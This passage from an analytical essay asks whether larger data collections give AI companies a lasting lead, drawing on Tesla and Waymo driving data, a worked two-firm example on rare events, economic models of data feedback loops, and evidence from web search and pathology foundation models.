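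The mix of roads can also make the software look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of federal reports, found that crashes with FSD had risen faster than miles driven with it. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36 to 42 percent. More city driving would raise the crash rate even if the software hadn't changed.

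Driver interventions would show problems before they led to crashes. As of October 2024, Tesla had not released data on them, according to Fortune (2024), which cited volunteers' reports of about 125 miles between interventions. In mid-2025, Fortune (2025) reported roughly 340 miles between critical interventions. Volunteers are not a random sample, the two figures count different kinds of intervention, and both are for software that Tesla has since replaced.

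### What the comparison can show

Waymo's service shows that a company doesn't need millions of customers' cars to operate driverless ones. Waymo had about a thousandth as many vehicles as Tesla has in the United States, but by June 2026 it had driven nearly 90 times as many driverless miles as Tesla had by October.

Tesla's recordings could still be valuable despite that lead. Lidar and maps may reduce the data needed to learn to drive, and Full Stack Economics suggests that the two companies chose differently on them mainly for business reasons. A taxi company can map a few cities and spread the price of an expensive sensor over many paid rides. Tesla sells cars that people can drive anywhere, so it would need maps of every road and a sensor cheap enough for every customer. Without them, its system has a harder task and might need more data to reach the same level.

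The companies also differ in age, computing power and permission to operate. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and can draw on Alphabet's computing resources. It logged more than 13 million test miles in California before getting its commercial driverless permit there, compared with 562 for Tesla since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Most of Tesla's taxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions, so its low California mileage partly reflects where it has chosen to operate.

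It is just as hard to tell what caused Tesla's recent growth. Its system, which doesn't use lidar, has now driven millions of miles with nobody supervising from inside the car, and recordings from customers may have been essential to that. But Tesla already had about 700,000 suitable cars in 2019, when Musk predicted thousands of driverless taxis by the end of 2020. Driverless rides began five years after that deadline, so fleet size alone can't explain the timing. It must also have depended on what Tesla learned to do with the recordings, on larger models and on more computing power.

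## How can a claim of data advantage be tested?

A data advantage is a lasting lead in product quality that a company gets from data its rivals can't obtain. A claim to have one is true only if all seven conditions in the table hold. The table also gives a figure that would support each condition.

| Condition | Supporting figure | Do companies publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company records more | Hours recorded and kept | Rarely, though many publish miles driven |
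| The extra recordings differ usefully | Separate examples of each rare situation | Rarely |
| It may lawfully keep and use them | Share of recordings whose consent or licence allows training, and for how long | Rarely, because contracts are usually private |
| It can label them or train without labels | Share of recordings used in training, and label errors for each class | Occasional totals, seldom with error rates |
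| The model still improves at that scale | A learning curve up to the present size, with rare situations scored separately | Sometimes, for research models |
| Customers notice | Change in sales or price after an improvement, with all else equal | Almost never |
| Rivals can't buy or imitate the result | Time and money a rival would need to reach the same score | No, though company sales give a hint |

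Miles driven, the figure companies publish most readily, is the weakest evidence of a data advantage. A better test would be for the company to train one model on all its recordings and another on a random thousandth of them, then score both on real examples of rare situations. If a rival has a thousandth as much data, the difference in scores shows roughly how much the extra recordings improve the model. The company could publish the result without revealing any recordings. It would still have to show that the rival couldn't close the gap without collecting more recordings.

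### A billion hours against a million

Suppose firm A has recorded a billion hours of driving and firm B a million, but each can afford to label only 10,000 hours. For common scenes, such as cars waiting at a red light, their training sets are the same size, because the labelling budget limits both.

For an event that happens once per million hours, such as a ladder falling off a van at speed, A would have an average of 1,000 recordings and B would have an average of one, with a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) that B has none.

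| Event happens once per | A's recordings of it | B's recordings of it | In 10,000 random hours, either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 million hours | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million hours | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If both firms label random hours, A's larger stock doesn't help with falling ladders either. A has to find them first, but labelling them then takes little work, since 1,000 ten-second clips add up to less than three hours of video. A trigger that catches 30 percent of falling ladders would give A about 300 examples and B most likely none.

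Hestness and colleagues' image classifiers needed about 25 examples of each class. If a driving model needs about as many of each kind of event, B has enough examples of anything that happens at least once per 40,000 hours, and A has enough of anything that happens at least once per 40 million hours. A's advantage is therefore greatest for events between those two frequencies. A model with better pre-training might need only five examples. Both A and B would then have enough examples of rarer events, but the rarest events A could cover would still be 1,000 times rarer than the rarest B could.

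One kind of rare event may not matter much, but there are many kinds. If 1,000 kinds each happen once per million hours, a car meets one of them every 1,000 hours on average. B has recorded about 630 of the kinds, most of them only once or twice, while A has about 1,000 examples of every kind.

B can catch up on events this rare. It needs another 24 million hours to expect 25 recordings of each kind, which 3,000 cars driving 20 hours a day would record in 400 days. The same fleet would take about 46 years to match A's full billion hours.

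If labels become nearly free, each firm can label everything it has recorded, and A's training set will be 1,000 times as large as B's. A will also no longer have to guess which events to search for, provided the labelling software recognises them. But the extra data may help little on common scenes. If we extend NVIDIA's path-error curve to these amounts of data, far beyond the hours it covers, A's average error is only about 1 percent lower than B's.

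The price per image must also be extremely low for labelling to be "nearly free" at A's scale. At one cent per image and the earlier sampling rate of 1,440 images per hour of driving, B would pay $14.4 million to label its whole stock and A would pay $14.4 billion. If A had only B's budget, the two training sets would again be equal in size. Even at a fortieth of that price, A would still pay $360 million, so its advantage would depend on its money as well as its recordings.

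### When a lead feeds itself

Supporters of the data-advantage argument usually describe a loop in which a better product attracts more customers, whose data improve the product further. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that compete on price while learning from their customers. The value of a firm's product to a customer is

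standalone value + what the firm has learned from past customers

The second term grows with the number of customers served, up to a maximum. Once both firms have reached their maximum, the firm with the higher total wins, and it no longer matters which had more data at the start. Before that, a firm with less data can win by charging less while it learns.

Suppose both firms have the same costs. The incumbent's product is worth 10 a year to each customer and can't improve. The entrant's is worth 8 now but would be worth 11 after a year of learning. The incumbent can lower its price to cost, so the entrant must charge 2 below cost to win the customers this year. From next year, the entrant can earn 1 per customer every year. If it values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, the later profits are worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 today, so losing 2 this year is a good investment.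 If it values each year's profit at only half the previous year's, the later profits are worth 1, which is less than the loss, so the incumbent keeps its customers.

In the basic version of the model, a firm that wins once keeps winning, because its product goes on improving while the loser's stays the same. So a lead can last, but the firm with more data today won't necessarily gain it.

The strength of the loop depends on the learning curve and on how many customers a better product attracts. With the exponent of 0.35 measured on ImageNet, 10 percent more data cuts the error above the floor by 3.3 percent. For the loop to sustain itself, that small improvement would have to attract about 10 percent more customers.

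This might happen close to a safety threshold. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, point out that going from 90 to 99.99 percent accuracy may take far more data than reaching 90 percent, but most of the economic value may come from this last step. A driving system that still needs supervision can't replace a taxi driver, but a slight improvement might change that. A company that has passed the threshold may gain far less from the next improvement.

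A clip of a falling ladder from one car can improve the software in every car. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning. A product can also learn about one user, as a thermostat does when it adapts to a household, which gives that user a reason not to switch. They consider a lead most defensible when a product learns in both ways. Perception systems learn little about individual users, so a customer who switches to another company's car loses almost no personalization.

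### Evidence from web search

Economists have tested two links in the chain using search engines, which also learn from their users. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They kept its algorithm fixed, changed only the amount of user data it received, and had people rate the results without telling them which search engine had produced them. More data substantially improved results for rare searches but made almost no difference for popular ones.

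Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular searches. For rare searches, which made up 74 percent of the traffic, Cliqz's results were much worse than for popular ones, while Google's were only slightly worse. The pattern matches the two-firm example, except that rare searches matter to a search engine because there are so many of them, whereas a single rare driving event can matter by itself if it kills somebody.

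Klein and colleagues also cite Bajari and colleagues (2019), who found that Amazon's forecasts became more accurate as the record of past sales grew longer, though the gains shrank.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found much smaller benefits from data. They used Bing's records to estimate how much its results improve as it collects more searches. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a common measure of relevance, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Bing already has far more data than Cliqz had, so it is probably further along the learning curve. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it depends on strong assumptions.

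They also tested whether customers notice quality. In an experiment with 2,354 people, they paid some Google users to switch to Bing, and for part of this group software reversed the order of Bing's results. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. On these results, sharing Google's data with Bing would barely change either company's market share. (One of the five economists has consulted for Google in litigation, three have worked at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied data.)

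Passengers would find it even harder to judge a driverless taxi's safety from experience. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, someone who took 1,000 five-mile trips would expect 0.003 such crashes, or half as many if the service were twice as safe. Regulators, insurers and news reports are more likely to reveal the difference. Passengers would more easily notice hesitant driving, long waits or a service that doesn't cover their street.

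### How long old recordings stay useful

Data also lose value as they age. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text were as useful for predicting the next word as 50 megabytes of new text. If value keeps halving every seven years, a company that collects at a constant rate can never hold more than the equivalent of about ten years of new data (7 / ln 2 ≈ 10.1). A new company collecting at the same rate would reach half that limit after seven years.

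Data loses value as it ages, which weakens the advantage of having started early but not that of having a larger fleet. A company that records twice as much each year as a competitor will still have twice as much useful data once both have been collecting for long enough. Street scenes may age differently from text. A pedestrian in a 2019 recording looks much like one today, but a new camera or a change in traffic rules can suddenly make old recordings less useful.

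### A hospital archive against public data

Pathology, the study of disease in tissue samples, allows a more direct test than driving does, because outsiders can compare models trained on private archives with models trained on public data. Many hospitals now scan thin slices of tissue into very large images called slides. Paige, a company spun off from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in 2017, trained its software on the hospital's archive.

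In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Virchow on about 1.5 million of the hospital's slides, without labels. They then took Virchow and three earlier models and used labelled samples to train a cancer detector on the output of each. The Virchow detector had an AUC of 0.950, where AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random sample with cancer above a random one without. The detector based on UNI, a model trained on 100,000 slides, had an AUC of 0.940. When both caught 95 percent of cancers, the Virchow detector raised 36 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy samples.

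The larger archive can't explain all of Virchow's lead over UNI. Virchow also has 632 million parameters, at least twice as many as earlier pathology models. Its lead was unusually large for cervical cancer (0.875 against 0.830), but neither Virchow nor its detector had trained on cervical tissue, so the advantage there didn't come from having more slides of that tissue.

Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025), in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, compared models trained on very different numbers of slides. The researchers all work at the company Kaiko.AI or the Netherlands Cancer Institute, and the two Midnight models in the table are their own. The last column shows results from a test with only ten labelled images per class.

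| Model | Slides used in training | Average score | Score with ten labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0 | 0.674 | 0.721 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000, all public | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Midnight-92k | 92,000 | 0.767 | 0.882 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.776 | 0.885 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 | 0.835 |

On average, the model trained on 12,000 public slides scored within 0.003 of the one trained on 258 times as many, but training on only about 1,000 slides gave a far worse result. The two Midnight models give the most direct comparison because they differ only in their slides. Adding 80,000 private slides raised the average by 0.004, all of it from the test with ten labels per class, where the gain was 0.079. The private slides were therefore most useful where labels were scarce. Karasikov and colleagues warn against concluding that small datasets are always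 enough, and think that today's training methods don't make full use of large ones.

Other comparisons give mixed results on the value of scale. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaX*, found that models trained on more slides generally did better across 161 tasks, but their own model, trained on 104,569 public slides, had the best average. *Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* also found a significant difference between models trained on fewer than 100,000 slides and those trained on more. Both studies compare models that differ in design as well as data. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) varied the amount of data while keeping its mix the same. The gains shrank as the data grew, though performance on a difficult 30-class task kept improving.

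The variety of the slides may matter more than their number. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, tested 19 models on 31 tasks. Virchow averaged 0.67 and UNI 0.68, so Virchow's lead in cancer detection didn't carry over to these tasks, most of which involved predicting molecular features or a patient's outlook. For tasks about tissue appearance, scores rose significantly with the number of patients and the range of organs in the training data, but not with the number of slides. This evidence is only moderate because the study compared so few models.

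Labels gave Paige a clearer advantage. Its commercial prostate product had trained on 66,713 labelled tissue blocks and scored 0.995. The detector based on Virchow had only 2,829 labelled prostate samples and scored 0.980. A rival with a good general model could come close to Paige's score with about 4 percent as many labels, but Paige's product still made noticeably fewer mistakes. The Virchow detector did as well or better on some rare variants.

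In 2025 the health-data company Tempus AI bought Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in stock. According to MedTech Dive, this was less than 40 percent of the money Paige was known to have raised. Tempus got almost 7 million slides, so it paid at most about $12 per slide, even if the software and its regulatory clearances were worth nothing. The price may reflect Paige's costs and sales as much as its data, but the purchase shows that a rival could buy one of the largest archives in the field. Fierce Biotech's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* reports that Paige had licensed its slides and clinical data from the hospital, so its right to use them depended on a contract.

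### What erodes a lead and what protects it

Open vision models now provide some of the performance that used to require a private archive. In the comparison by Karasikov and colleagues, a network with random parameters averaged 0.493, so training on ordinary photographs alone closed about two thirds of the gap between that network and Virchow2. Both the Midnight models and DaX started from open models of this kind. General models that handle text and images may further reduce the lead of specialist models. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested how well models identify similar tissue images despite differences between datasets. Even the cheapest general models beat the specialist ones, and specialist models trained on over 100 million image tiles did no better than those trained on far fewer.

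Public datasets help a new company with common scenes but hardly at all with rare ones. Motional's nuPlan contains under 2,000 hours of driving, so an event that happens once per million hours has less than a 0.2 percent chance of appearing in it. Labelling suppliers also reduce any one company's data advantage, since a supplier that serves several rivals can bring trained workers and tested methods to each.

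Simulation could reduce A's lead on falling ladders, because once B knows that ladders fall off vans, it can simulate as many examples as it likes. But B's single recording may show only one way this happens, and simulated ladders may bounce or catch the light differently from real ones. B can train on the simulated examples, but one real example is too few to check whether the training worked.

A can make that check by keeping 500 of its 1,000 recordings for testing. If its system misses 5 percent of the ladders, A can measure the miss rate to within about two percentage points. Private test data are also valuable in pathology, where Neidlinger and colleagues tested the models on patient records that no developer had used for training, so no model could have been trained on the answers.

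Special sensors protect a lead in a similar way, because recordings from one company's cameras and lidars are less useful to a rival with different equipment. The recordings also become less useful to the company itself when it changes its sensors. A rival can imitate a new feature on a car's touchscreen within months, but it can't easily copy improvements to a perception system by looking at the product, because those improvements are changes to millions of parameters.

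Governments can also force a company to share its data. The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives rival search engines the right to ask dominant ones for data on users' searches. Klein and colleagues think such sharing is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. In Hagiu and Wright's model, sharing can even leave customers worse off, because firms that expect to share their data have less reason to offer low prices while they collect it.
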